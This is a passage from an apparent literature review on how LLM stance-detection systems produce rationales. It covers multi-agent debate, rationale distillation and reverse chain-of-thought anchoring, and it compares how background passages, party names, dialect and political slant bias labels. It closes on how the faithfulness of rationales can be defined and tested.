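Each of the three debaters argues for the stance given in its prompt, and at least two of them argue for a wrong label on every tweet. A persuasive argument for "against" is therefore no evidence that the tweet opposes the target. Each argument is a post-hoc rationale for its assigned stance, but it can still influence the label the judge chooses afterward.

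The arguments seem to influence the judge. When Lan and colleagues removed the debate and gave the judge the analyses directly, the score fell from 71.0 to 39.2 on the legalization of abortion, from 67.5 to 53.4 on climate change and from 70.8 to 59.6 on atheism. Removing the domain specialist had a much smaller effect, lowering the scores on five targets by 0.1 to 3.1 points and raising the score on the feminist movement by 1.0. Removing the specialist understates the value of background knowledge, because the same model plays all the roles and can recall a fact in any of them.

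In SMART-D, the multi-agent system of Sabbaghan and colleagues, a manager prompt selects three to seven workers and gives each one an angle, such as sarcasm or hashtags. The workers write a few sentences each and are not allowed to name a stance. The manager then receives the tweet, the target and these explanations, and picks the label.

One experiment with a manager-and-workers system comes close to testing whether the explanations influence the labels. Normally the same model fills both roles, but here the manager could choose workers from three different models. On COVID-19-Stance, Mistral's score as manager rose from 75.99 to 85.23, while Gemini's fell from 86.07 to 82.09 and Llama's from 81.31 to 78.78. The managers were the same models labeling the same tweets, so the explanations must have affected many of the labels. However, these averages don't show which explanation mattered for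 which tweet. Workers can also hint at a stance without naming it, for instance by writing that the tweet's author mocks a policy.

### Passing the rationale to another classifier

In COLA's final output, the judge gives the label first and then an explanation of up to 100 tokens. An explanation in that position can't have influenced the label. Lan and colleagues tested its quality by giving it to plain GPT-3.5 along with the tweet, on the whole SemEval dataset:

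| Target | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with COLA's explanation | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 69.0 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Hillary Clinton | 74.0 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| Feminist movement | 59.1 | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| Legalization of abortion | 52.0 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| Atheism | 8.1 | 61.9 | 62.3 |
| Climate change | 24.7 | 54.5 | 64.0 |

They conclude that the explanations are clear and logical. The scores do show that the explanations carry useful information, but part of that information may be the label itself. One explanation they print ends by stating that the evidence indicates a stance against Clinton, so GPT-3.5 could score well by copying the conclusion and ignoring the reasons. Even if GPT-3.5 used the reasons, that would show how it reached its own label, not how COLA's judge reached its label.

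KIRP, from Huang and colleagues, is designed so that a large language model writes the reasoning and a smaller trained network then predicts the label. KIRP uses four labels because it separates texts that are neutral about the target from texts that are irrelevant to it.

The first stage adds knowledge. Huang and colleagues build a graph of entities and relations from Wikipedia and news reports. For each tweet, they extract the part of the graph around the entities it mentions, and a neural network fills in links that seem to be missing. The system can then replace a vague reference with an explicit one, such as "it" with "nuclear" in a tweet about wasted electricity and water. It also treats two entities as equivalent if they have the same relation to the same neighbor, and swaps them to create more versions of the text. A golf course and a football field are both sports facilities, so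 "golf courses waste water" becomes "football fields waste water".

That substitution produces a claim the tweet's author never made. Someone who thinks golf courses waste water may have no such complaint about football fields. The extra versions may help train a classifier, but a rationale about one of them doesn't necessarily apply to the original tweet.

In the second stage, the language model argues for each of the four labels, even where the label is wrong. It then looks for flaws in its own argument and judges whether the assumed stance is correct. Finally, it changes key entities in the text so that the assumed stance would hold. Huang and colleagues take what they call criteria from the arguments, and the language model's own stance label from the other two steps together.

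The third stage is the classifier. It receives the original data, the criteria and the language model's stance as one long text. BERT turns this text into a vector, *f*(*x*). A step called contrastive learning trains it to put texts with the same label close together and texts with different labels far apart. For each label *c*, the system averages the vectors of *N* training examples to get a typical point, or prototype, and assigns a new text to the nearest one:

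$$P_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x \in S_c} f(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_{c}\, d\big(f(x), P_c\big)$$

Here *S_c* is the set of examples with that label, and *d* is a distance. KIRP does this up to three times, first separating irrelevant texts from the rest, then neutral texts from those that take a side, and then favor from against.

The table gives F1 scores for KIRP and for DeepSeek-V4 with two kinds of prompt. The ToC prompt also makes the model argue for assumed stances and reflect on the arguments, but no trained classifier follows. KIRP-D is the researchers' own dataset of 43,909 Japanese tweets.

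| System | SemEval | WT-WT | KIRP-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, ordinary chain of thought | 81.74 | 81.29 | 71.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4, ToC | 83.91 | 83.31 | 74.50 |
| KIRP | 84.05 | 84.99 | 79.18 |

On SemEval, KIRP beats the ToC prompt by only 0.14 points. The knowledge graph and trained classifier seem more useful on the Japanese data.

### What the classifier can ignore

KIRP's classifier can reach a label in at least three ways. It can use the criteria as intended, classify the tweet directly as earlier BERT systems did without rationales, or copy the stance that the language model has already provided. In the last two cases, the criteria would be in the input but would not influence the label. The only way to force the label to depend on the criteria would be to withhold the tweet and the language model's stance, and KIRP gives the classifier both.

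Huang and colleagues' ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) give a partial answer. Removing all of the language model's output lowered the score on KIRP-D from 79.18 to 69.34, but this removes the stance label along with the criteria, so it can't show which of them the classifier was using. Removing only the criteria stage lowered the score to 72.13, below the 75.00 for an ordinary reasoning chain. That is better evidence that the criteria matter. But in the later stages the language model reflects on the argument from the criteria stage, so removing that stage probably makes the model's stance worse too. Removing the knowledge graph lowered the score to 73.18.

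One of their failed cases shows that the label may not follow from the reasoning even before the classifier is involved. A tweet overpraises Donald Trump's business skills and dismisses Kamala Harris for having none. The annotators labeled it "neutral" because it mocks Trump without supporting Harris. The language model's reflection included the possibility that the praise could be sarcastic, and even that the author might support Harris, but its conclusion was that the author supports Trump. Someone who read only the reflection would probably have predicted a different label.

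KIRP's label for a tweet also depends partly on how people labeled the other tweets used to train its classifier, and a rationale about that tweet would not include this. When Huang and colleagues corrupted half of the Japanese data by changing either the labels or the wording, KIRP's score dropped to 65.7, while prompting DeepSeek-R1 alone still scored 76.4. They attribute the difference to KIRP's contrastive learning, which relies on correct labels.

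### Explaining a label that someone else chose

Researchers can also use a large model's rationales to train a smaller one. For this they want rationales that lead to the correct label, and the easiest way to get them is to show the large model the label before it writes the rationale.

Yuan, Xi and Singh (2024), in *Reasoner Outperforms*, first asked GPT-3.5 to label the SemEval tweets. It scored 70.15, which they considered modest. They then gave it the annotators' label and asked for the reason. The answer had to begin by saying that the comment "is classified as" the given stance towards the topic "because", and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest.

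Yuan and colleagues describe the results as faithful, meaning that the rationales agree with the correct label. The rationales can't be faithful in the sense of reporting what led to the label, because human annotators chose the label and GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales afterward.

This method also produces a reason for every label, including the wrong ones. If annotators were wrong to label the Urgenda tweet "none", GPT-3.5 would still have to generate a reason why an excited message about a climate organization takes no side, and it could probably generate a convincing one.

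The smaller models, or students, were T5 and FlanT5, a version of T5 that its developers had trained to follow instructions. Each came in three sizes, and the researchers trained them on about 3,000 tweets in three ways. One group of students learned to output only the label. Another learned to write the rationale and then the label. The third learned to produce labels and rationales as two tasks, with the training loss

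$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{stance} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{rationale}$$

where a lower α puts more weight on the rationales. The scores are averages of F1 for "favor" and "against":

| Student | Parameters | Label only | Rationale, then label | Two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 80 million | 60.81 | 50.05 | 64.66 |
| T5 | 250 million | 65.54 | 58.46 | 67.40 |
| T5 | 780 million | 68.46 | 64.47 | 76.79 |
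| FlanT5 | 80 million | 66.30 | 54.13 | 66.80 |
| FlanT5 | 250 million | 73.56 | 60.89 | 74.53 |
| FlanT5 | 780 million | 78.76 | 72.29 | 79.72 |

The best student beat GPT-3.5 by 9.57 points, but little of that lead came from the rationales. The same student scored 78.76 when it learned from labels alone, so the rationales added about one point. Even that may be an overestimate, because the two-task scores use the best value of α for each model. The largest T5 gained more from rationales, 8.3 points. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also uneven because the students trained on tweets about the same five targets as the test tweets, so this isn't zero-shot stance detection.

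Writing the rationale first lowered every student model's score by 4 to 13 points. Yuan and colleagues explain that small models often write poor rationales, which then lead to wrong labels or no usable label. If so, the rationales had a strong, harmful influence on the labels.

### Is the student's rationale post-hoc too?

A student model trained on post-hoc rationales doesn't necessarily produce post-hoc rationales itself, because it isn't given the answer when it labels a new tweet. Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether its rationales reflect how it reaches its labels.

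When T5 is trained on two tasks, it produces the label in response to one prompt and the rationale in response to another, so the rationale can't affect the label. FlanT5 has a single prompt that asks for the stance before the explanation, so its rationale can't affect the label either. Both outputs come from the same network, so a rationale could still happen to describe what influenced the label. But the student model learned to write rationales by imitating GPT-3.5's explanations, and nothing in the training rewarded it for describing its own processing.

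When students write the rationale first, it can influence their label. But GPT-3.5's rationales had to open by stating the label, and Yuan and colleagues don't mention removing that opening before training. If they kept it, these students also chose a label within the first few words, and the reasoning that followed justified that choice.

### How a visible answer changes the reasoning

In this technique, generally called reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model sees a question *Q* and an answer *A* and writes a chain *R* that connects them. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects the chains and the student models. Its data are general chatbot requests, not stance detection, so the results carry over only by analogy.

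They are concerned that the teacher is given the answer when it writes its reasoning chains, but the student later has to reason without it. They call a chain's dependence on the answer "anchoring" and measure it in three ways.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the chain, leaving out words that are already in the question. Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps to predict each token of the chain. It uses entropy, *H*, which is a measure of uncertainty:

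$$A_{traj} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H(r_t \mid Q, r_{<t}) - H(r_t \mid Q, A, r_{<t})\Big]$$

Suppose a model without the answer assigns equal probability to four possible next words, an entropy of 2 bits. Given the answer, only two remain likely, and the entropy falls to 1 bit. The answer removes 1 bit of uncertainty at that point, and the measure averages these differences over the whole chain.

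Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the chain helps to predict the answer:

$$A_{prob} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token, and the researchers limit the score to between 0 and 1. If adding the chain to the model's context raises ℓ from −4 to −1, the score is 3/4 = 0.75. Sound reasoning should also make its conclusion more predictable, so a high score isn't bad in itself.

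Peng and colleagues tried telling the teacher not to reveal the answer while it reasons. They tested an ordinary and a stronger version of this instruction, using 5,000 chains for each method. The table gives their scores on a common scale, where lower means less dependence on the answer. The last column is the share of chains that scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring.

| Instruction to the teacher | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low on both |
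|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap, but the answer had a stronger effect on how the chain unfolded. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to. This is a possible explanation, but the anchoring scores don't test it directly.

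In their own remedy, shown in the last row of the table, the teacher first writes a skeleton, a list of steps that each have a tag, such as "plan", "retrieve", "infer" or "evaluate", and a short description that leaves out the result. It then follows the skeleton to write the full chain. For the tweet about Clinton's husband, the steps might be to identify the office, work out what the remark about the marriage implies, and evaluate the author's attitude. The teacher is given the answer at both stages, so the method reduces the chain's dependence on the answer but does not remove it.

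The researchers then trained students on 100,000 examples. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, the student Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on unrestricted reverse chains, 56.3 with skeletons, and 59.5 with skeletons from a teacher fine-tuned to write them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the same student scored 70.0 before this training, 33.3 after training on unrestricted chains, and 44.2 with skeletons from the fine-tuned teacher. Those skeletons therefore recovered only about 30% of the loss in mathematics.

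Two of the three measures would need careful interpretation in stance detection. The answer is one of three words, so lexical anchoring would mostly detect whether the rationale names the label. Probabilistic anchoring would be high for any chain that ends by stating the author's stance, as Stance Reasoner's chains do. Trajectory anchoring would be easier to apply, because researchers could compare how predictable GPT-3.5's rationales are with and without the annotators' label.

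There is some direct evidence that a visible label affects how models treat stance data. In *B-CARE*, Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) tried to identify which of a classifier's labels are most likely to be wrong. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate the evidence for every possible label from 0 to 3, and counted the classifier's label as risky if another label had stronger evidence. Llama was shown the classifier's label in only one of the two versions they ran.

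They scored the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one (ties count as half). Guessing would give 0.5. Over four datasets and three classifiers, the average was 0.735 when Llama didn't see the classifier's label and 0.710 when it did, and the score was higher without the label in all twelve combinations. This small difference fits the idea that a model rates the evidence for a label more favorably when it has been shown that label. The ratings are numbers, not written rationales, so the result is only indirect evidence about reasoning, but it is relevant to MPRF, where a language model scores reasoning paths that already have labels attached.

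### The systems side by side

In the table, "recall" means that the facts come from what a language model learned in training. The two kinds of student model from *Reasoner Outperforms* have separate rows because their rationales appear in different places.

| System | Source of background knowledge | Order of rationale and label | What the final classifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance Reasoner | Recall | Chain, then label, five times; then a vote | Tweet, target, six examples and the chain |
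| LC-CoT | A second language model, on request | Reason, then label | Text, target, retrieved facts and the reason |
| Chain of Stance | Recall, mainly in the first step | Five steps, then label | Text, target and all five steps |
| MPRF | Recall | Four paths with their own labels, then the final label | Only the paths' labels and scores |
| COLA | Recall, mainly by the domain specialist | An argument for each label, then the label, then an explanation | Tweet, target and three arguments |
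| SMART-D | Recall | Explanations without labels, then the label | Tweet, target and explanations |
| KIRP | A graph built from Wikipedia and news, plus recall | Arguments for four labels, then the language model's stance, then the final label | Tweet, target, criteria and the language model's stance |
| *Reasoner Outperforms*, GPT-3.5 as teacher | Recall | Correct label, then rationale | No classifier, as annotators chose the label |
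| *Reasoner Outperforms*, student with two tasks | Training on labeled tweets and the teacher's rationales | Label separate from the rationale (T5) or before it (FlanT5) | Tweet and target |
| *Reasoner Outperforms*, student that explains first | Training on labeled tweets and the teacher's rationales | Rationale, then label | Tweet, target and its own rationale |

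## Does added background information improve the label or bias it?

Added background knowledge is meant to help the model interpret the text. Adding a Wikipedia summary usually raised the scores of fine-tuned BERT classifiers. Studies of larger language models disagree about whether such passages still help, and some find that the label shifts towards the attitude expressed in the added text.

Background information can help a reader interpret a text. Knowing what @POTUS refers to, for example, helps with the tweet about Clinton's husband. But background information can also slant how the target looks. A passage that presents school closures as harmful is no evidence of what a particular tweet's author thinks about them. One passage can do both, so a system can't simply keep the useful passages and throw out the slanted ones.

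### Wikipedia excerpts and web summaries

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, tested eight language models on 12 targets from COVID-19-Stance, P-Stance and SemEval. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 in four sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. All are small or old by current standards.

Each model labeled the same tweets under five conditions. It received no passage, a Wikipedia excerpt about the target, a summary that GPT-4o mini wrote after a web search, or one of two rewrites of the Wikipedia excerpt. GPT-4o mini had to make one rewrite favor the target and the other oppose it, discreetly and without changing the facts. The prompt introduced the passage as information that "can be helpful" and asked for a one-word answer.

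The table gives the change in F1 compared with no passage, in points, averaged over the eight models.

| Dataset | Wikipedia | Web summary | Wikipedia, rewritten against | Wikipedia, rewritten in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19-Stance | −6.3 | −10.0 | −12.4 | −8.6 |
| P-Stance | −1.1 | −0.8 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| SemEval | −4.0 | −4.7 | −12.8 | −6.8 |

Adding the unaltered Wikipedia excerpt lowered F1 in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy in all 24. The largest drop in F1 was 15.7 points with the unaltered excerpts (Llama 3.2 3B on P-Stance), 18.3 with web summaries (Claude 3 Haiku on COVID-19-Stance), and 27.9 with the rewritten excerpts (Llama 3.2 3B on SemEval). Larger models lost less. With the unaltered excerpt, Qwen2.5 32B lost 3.8 points on COVID-19-Stance and 1.8 on SemEval.

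All four gains in F1 from the ordinary excerpt were on P-Stance, and they probably came from how F1 was calculated. Without a passage, for instance, Qwen2.5 14B had an accuracy of 81.7 but an F1 of only 54.2, about two thirds as high. That would happen if the model sometimes answered "none", which isn't a valid label in P-Stance, and the scoring program included an F1 of zero for that label in the average. A passage that stopped the model from answering "none" would then raise F1 even if more of its labels were wrong.

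Nguyen and Kim also retrained He and colleagues' BERT system. Adding the Wikipedia excerpt changed its F1 by +0.2, +1.1 and −2.3 points on the three datasets. The system had evidently learned not to rely much on the excerpt because it was trained on labeled tweets about the same targets.

### Do the labels move towards the passage?

To find out why the passages hurt, Nguyen and Kim asked four of the models to label the passage itself. They then measured whether that label became more common among the tweets once the model had the passage, which they call the net adoption rate:

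$$\mathrm{NAR} = P\big(M(x \mid t, T) = s\big) - P\big(M(x \mid \varnothing, T) = s\big)$$

Here *M* is the model, *x* a tweet, *T* the target, *t* the passage and *s* the label that the model gave the passage. The symbol ∅ means no passage. A second measure, the harmful adoption rate, is the share of all tweets that switched to *s* and became wrong, minus the share that switched to *s* and became right.

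Suppose a model labels a background passage "against" school closures. Out of 200 tweets, it labels 60 "against" without the passage and 76 with it, because 20 tweets switch to "against" and 4 switch away. The net adoption rate is (20 − 4)/200 = 0.08. If 14 of the 20 new labels are wrong and 6 are right, the harmful adoption rate is (14 − 6)/200 = 0.04.

The mean net adoption rate was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in 10 of 12 when the researchers used the passage's sentiment instead of its stance. The harmful adoption rate was positive in every combination, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model already labels most tweets correctly, almost any push towards one label will introduce more errors than it corrects.

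The rewritten excerpts are stronger evidence that slant matters. If GPT-4o mini followed its instructions, it changed the excerpts' attitude but not their facts. On COVID-19-Stance and SemEval, the excerpts rewritten to oppose the target lowered F1 two to three times as much as the originals did. But the originals also lowered scores, so either ordinary Wikipedia text already contains some slant or something else about the passages interferes with the models' predictions.

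### Reasoning chains and fine-tuning

Nguyen and Kim tested whether step-by-step reasoning would help the same four models separate the passage's attitude from the author's. Their prompts told the model to integrate the information but "do NOT automatically adopt the stance of it". One version asked only for step-by-step reasoning, and the other added solved examples that the researchers had written for each target and type of passage.

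The passages still lowered performance in most cases. The largest drop in F1, averaged over passage types, was 16.7 points without examples (Claude 3 Haiku) and 9.5 points with examples (GPT-4o mini), both on COVID-19-Stance. The passages therefore influenced the labels even though each model wrote out its reasoning first and was directly warned not to copy the passage's stance.

Nguyen and Kim's experiment shows that the passage biases the labels, but they did not inspect the reasoning chains to see whether these disclose its influence. Some chains may openly cite the passage as a reason for the label, while others may discuss only the tweet.

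Fine-tuning removed most of the accuracy loss caused by the background passages. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on labeled tweets with the passages included, using LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters. The passages lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points before training and by 0.1 or 0.4 points after three rounds, depending on the number of added parameters.

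Nguyen and Kim point out that, in the version with more added parameters, 25 of 48 cases still scored below the same model without a passage. That is about the half expected by chance if the passages had no effect, so the trained models seem to have learned to ignore the passages. This remedy also requires labeled tweets about the target, so it isn't zero-shot.

### Short descriptions and information about the author

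In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) got a better result from a similar kind of information. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Ministral 3 14B on four collections of tweets, including a new German one about government measures against COVID-19. They kept only the tweets whose author data they could still retrieve, which left about a fifth of each English dataset.

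GPT-4o mini wrote two kinds of context in advance: a short description of the target, and context for the individual tweet, which it was told not to interpret. The researchers also tried adding the tweet author's username, biography and up to ten similar tweets by the same person. The table gives the change in F1, in points, averaged over the four models when the prompt had no solved examples.

| Added information | German tweets | COVID-19-Stance | SemEval | WT-WT |
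|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the target | −0.4 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +3.5 |
| Context for the tweet | −4.1 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Username | −2.8 | +2.8 | +0.2 | −2.9 |
| Biography | −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.5 | −4.0 |
| Other tweets by the author | not available | +4.5 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Only target descriptions helped fairly consistently. With ten solved examples in the prompt, they raised the average on all four datasets, by 0.2 to 4.0 points. Information about the author had mixed effects, and context written for the specific tweet lowered the average on every dataset.

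Many individual labels changed, which these averages don't show. On SemEval, tweet-specific context changed 17% of GPT-OSS's labels from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. Adding the author's other tweets tended to move labels away from neutral. On COVID-19-Stance, when these tweets turned a correct label into a wrong one, the new label was "favor" or "against" 96% of the time.

The tweet-specific context often contained an interpretation despite the instruction not to include one. Using a list of phrases such as "criticizes" and "expresses doubt", Beck and colleagues found attitude words in 40% to 49% of these contexts on three of the datasets. With GPT-OSS on SemEval, contexts with attitude words lowered F1 by 0.8 points, while those without them raised it by 3.5. On COVID-19-Stance, F1 rose by 0.7 points with attitude words and 4.8 without them. This suggests that interpretation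 may make the context less helpful, but the two groups contain different tweets, and the difference disappeared or reversed on two datasets when the prompt included solved examples.

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores for all four models on the three English datasets, but the format may have caused the drop. The prompt put "let's think step by step" after the slot for the label, and the program forced the output into a fixed format. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 61.9 to 13.4 on COVID-19-Stance, which looks more like a formatting failure than poor reasoning. Beck and colleagues analyzed only the labels and did not check whether any reasoning mentioned the added context.

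Information about the author can be much more useful when the label describes the author. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, gave seven models a summary of a forum user's earlier posts and asked whether a new post was left or right. Accuracy rose by 17.5 to 38.5 points, reaching 74% for the best model. However, the correct answer was the user's declared political affiliation, not the stance of the post, and earlier posts can reveal that affiliation even if the new one is about something else.

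### Why do the two studies disagree?

The results conflict most clearly on COVID-19-Stance and SemEval. Wikipedia excerpts lowered the average score by 6.3 and 4.0 points, respectively, while short descriptions raised it by 3.5 and 5.1. Both types of text give general information about the target, so the kind of information doesn't obviously explain the difference.

Better models don't fully explain it either, because both studies tested Qwen2.5 32B. It lost 3.8 and 1.8 points with the Wikipedia excerpts and gained 1.8 and 6.2 with the descriptions. Nguyen and Kim ran a compressed version of the model, and the two groups tested different selections of tweets, but neither difference seems likely to reverse the effect.

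Nguyen and Kim found no correlation between a passage's length and the change in performance, though longer passages were associated with more "favor" labels. GPT-4o mini had a limit of 200 tokens for each description, while Wikipedia excerpts can be longer. Beck and colleagues tested length only for the author's other tweets, and the harm didn't increase steadily with length.

Slant is the better-supported explanation. Both studies found signs that attitudes in the added text affect the label, and a brief definition has less room for them than a long article. But even a definition may not be neutral. The one for school closures mentions their impact on learning, emotional well-being and social development. GPT-4o mini also wrote the web summaries that lowered scores in Nguyen and Kim's study, so having a model write the passage doesn't guarantee that it will help.

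The order of the prompt could matter too, although neither group tested this. Nguyen and Kim put the passage after the tweet, immediately before the list of labels. Beck and colleagues put the description first and the tweet last. A model may give more weight to the text it processed most recently, or misidentify whose stance it should judge. This is conjecture, but running both kinds of passage in both prompts would be an easy test.

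### The author's apparent group

A label can also depend on information that nobody supplied as evidence, such as the tweet's tone. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that models showed more bias towards particular stance labels on texts with positive or negative sentiment, and on contested targets such as Donald Trump and abortion.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, ran the cleanest test of whether naming the author's group changes the label. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and changed only the name of the party. For example, in "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", they replaced "we" with "we Greens", "we Social Democrats" and so on. Four models (two versions each of GPT and Llama) labeled every version as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration.

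Compared with naming no party, naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to assign a "positive" label, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to assign a "negative" one. Naming these two parties also affected the human coders in the original experiment, but naming the two centrist parties affected only the models. The size of the effect depends on the statistical analysis. With the same analysis as for the human coders, the effect of naming the Greens was 45.6 points for the models and 22 for people.

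Letting the party's name affect the label is a bias when the statement is already clear, or when the label is supposed to describe only the words. But "modern and objective" is vague, and someone who knows the Freedom Party's record could reasonably take it to mean strict limits, so the party's name is relevant knowledge in that case. Vallejo Vera and Driggers compared labels, not rationales, so their results don't show whether a model's rationale would mention the party's name when it affected the label.

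### Dialect and difficult writing

Most tweets don't mention the author's group, but the writing can suggest one. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) uses existing data to test Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B, Flan-T5-large and GPT-3.5 for effects of dialect and reading difficulty.

To compare dialects, the researchers used an automatic classifier to sort the P-Stance tweets into African American English and Standard American English. It found only 339 tweets in African American English, so they compared these with equally large samples of tweets in Standard American English. To measure difficulty, they applied a standard readability formula, based on word and sentence length, to online debate posts and to tweets about Trump and Biden.

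They measured bias by equal opportunity, which compares how often a model recognizes the same true stance in two groups. For posts against marijuana, with simply written posts as the group of interest, it is

$$EO = P(\hat{y} = \text{against} \mid y = \text{against}, \text{simple}) - P(\hat{y} = \text{against} \mid y = \text{against}, \text{not simple})$$

where *y* is the annotators' label and *ŷ* is the model's. If a model recognizes 80% of the harder posts against marijuana but only 40% of the simple ones, the score is −0.4. Mistral's largest gap on this topic was about that size. Mistral, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 all tended to label simple posts as less opposed to marijuana and complex posts as more opposed.

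The table gives the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction. Zero would mean no difference between groups.

| | Mistral | Llama | Falcon | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Dialect | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The evidence on dialect is weak. The abstract reports that models associate African American English with opposition to Trump, but the results section describes "very little bias" and finds that association only in Flan-T5. The averages in the table can't be negative, so random variation alone makes them greater than zero. With fewer than 60 tweets in African American English for each combination of politician and stance, gaps of several points could easily be due to chance.

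The gaps between simple and complex posts are larger, but the samples are small too. Only 626 posts were about marijuana, and 29% of those were against it. Simple and complex posts also differ in content. Simple posts may express opposition less directly, for instance, which would make them harder to label for reasons unrelated to a stereotype. Rewriting the same post at several levels of difficulty would separate the effect of difficulty from that of content.

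Dubreuil and colleagues told the models to answer with a single word, so they had no rationales to inspect and did not test disclosure either.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning stances

In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (ICWSM 2025), Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) tested whether models recognize stances from one side of American politics better than stances from the other. They sorted 4,105 labeled examples into 2,606 right-leaning and 1,499 left-leaning stances. The examples came from SemEval, a second set of tweets about the 2016 election, and a set of news articles. Eight models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, labeled the examples using four prompts.

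The gaps were large, but they changed direction. With the prompt that simply names the target, the models' average F1 scores were as follows:

| Dataset | Left-leaning stances | Right-leaning stances |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 2016 election tweets | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| News articles | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The paper's text gives the opposite direction for both sets of tweets, so the direction of each gap is uncertain. Either way, the gap reverses between two datasets from the same period, and a general preference for the left or the right would not easily explain that. Ng and colleagues conclude that the difference depends mainly on the data.

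Their way of sorting SemEval suggests another explanation, because every left-leaning stance favors its target, such as feminism or legal abortion, and every right-leaning stance opposes its target. A model that outputs "favor" too often would score well on the left-leaning group without any political bias. The election tweets avoid this problem because each side includes support for one candidate and opposition to the other.

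Ng and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by having the models reason about the political bias of the statement before its stance, but they found no statistically significant difference between any of the four prompts. Two of the prompts produced written explanations, but the researchers analyzed only the labels and did not check whether the explanations mentioned politics as a reason for them.

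### What a rationale could leave out

In all of these experiments, a model could write a sensible rationale without mentioning what changed its label. For example, if the statement about a "modern and objective immigration policy" comes from the Greens, a model might label it positive and explain that "modern" suggests openness. The same model might label it negative if it comes from the Freedom Party, and explain that "objective" suggests strict criteria.

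These two rationales are invented, but each is plausible and cites only the statement's own words. A reader given either one would have no reason to suspect that the party's name had determined the label. The same could happen with a slanted passage about school closures, if the rationale quoted only the tweet.

Finding such omissions requires comparing versions of the same input, as cue-injection tests do. Nguyen and Kim's experiments already provide most of the necessary data, because their models wrote chains for the same tweets with and without a passage. Someone could select the tweets whose labels changed and count how many of the new chains mention the passage.

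## What does it mean for a rationale to be faithful, and how is that tested?

Counting the reasoning chains that mention a slanted passage would measure disclosure, which is only one part of faithfulness. A rationale can also reach the correct label, state true facts and sound convincing without being faithful.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

| Property | Question | How to find out |
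|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Is the label right? | Compare it with the annotators' label |
| True background facts | Are the facts in the rationale true? | Check them against a reliable source |
| Plausibility | Does the rationale convince people? | Ask people |
| Influence | Did the written chain affect the label? | Change the chain and see whether the label changes |
| Disclosure | Does the rationale mention what moved the label? | Change the input, then look for that change in the new rationale |

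One premise in Stance Reasoner is that the author of the Urgenda tweet is excited about an organization that tackles climate change. If the model output "favor" only because "exciting" is a positive word, the premise would be true and plausible but would not have influenced the label.

A rationale can also be false but faithful. This would happen if a model had wrongly learned that Urgenda is an oil company, labeled the tweet "against" for that reason, and stated that reason in its rationale.

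Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would already have to understand the model's process, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against using correct labels in the test, since a model's wrong predictions have causes too. By these standards, the manual check of Stance Reasoner's chains doesn't measure their faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, similarly treat agreement with the words people highlight as a measure of plausibility.

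An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system works.

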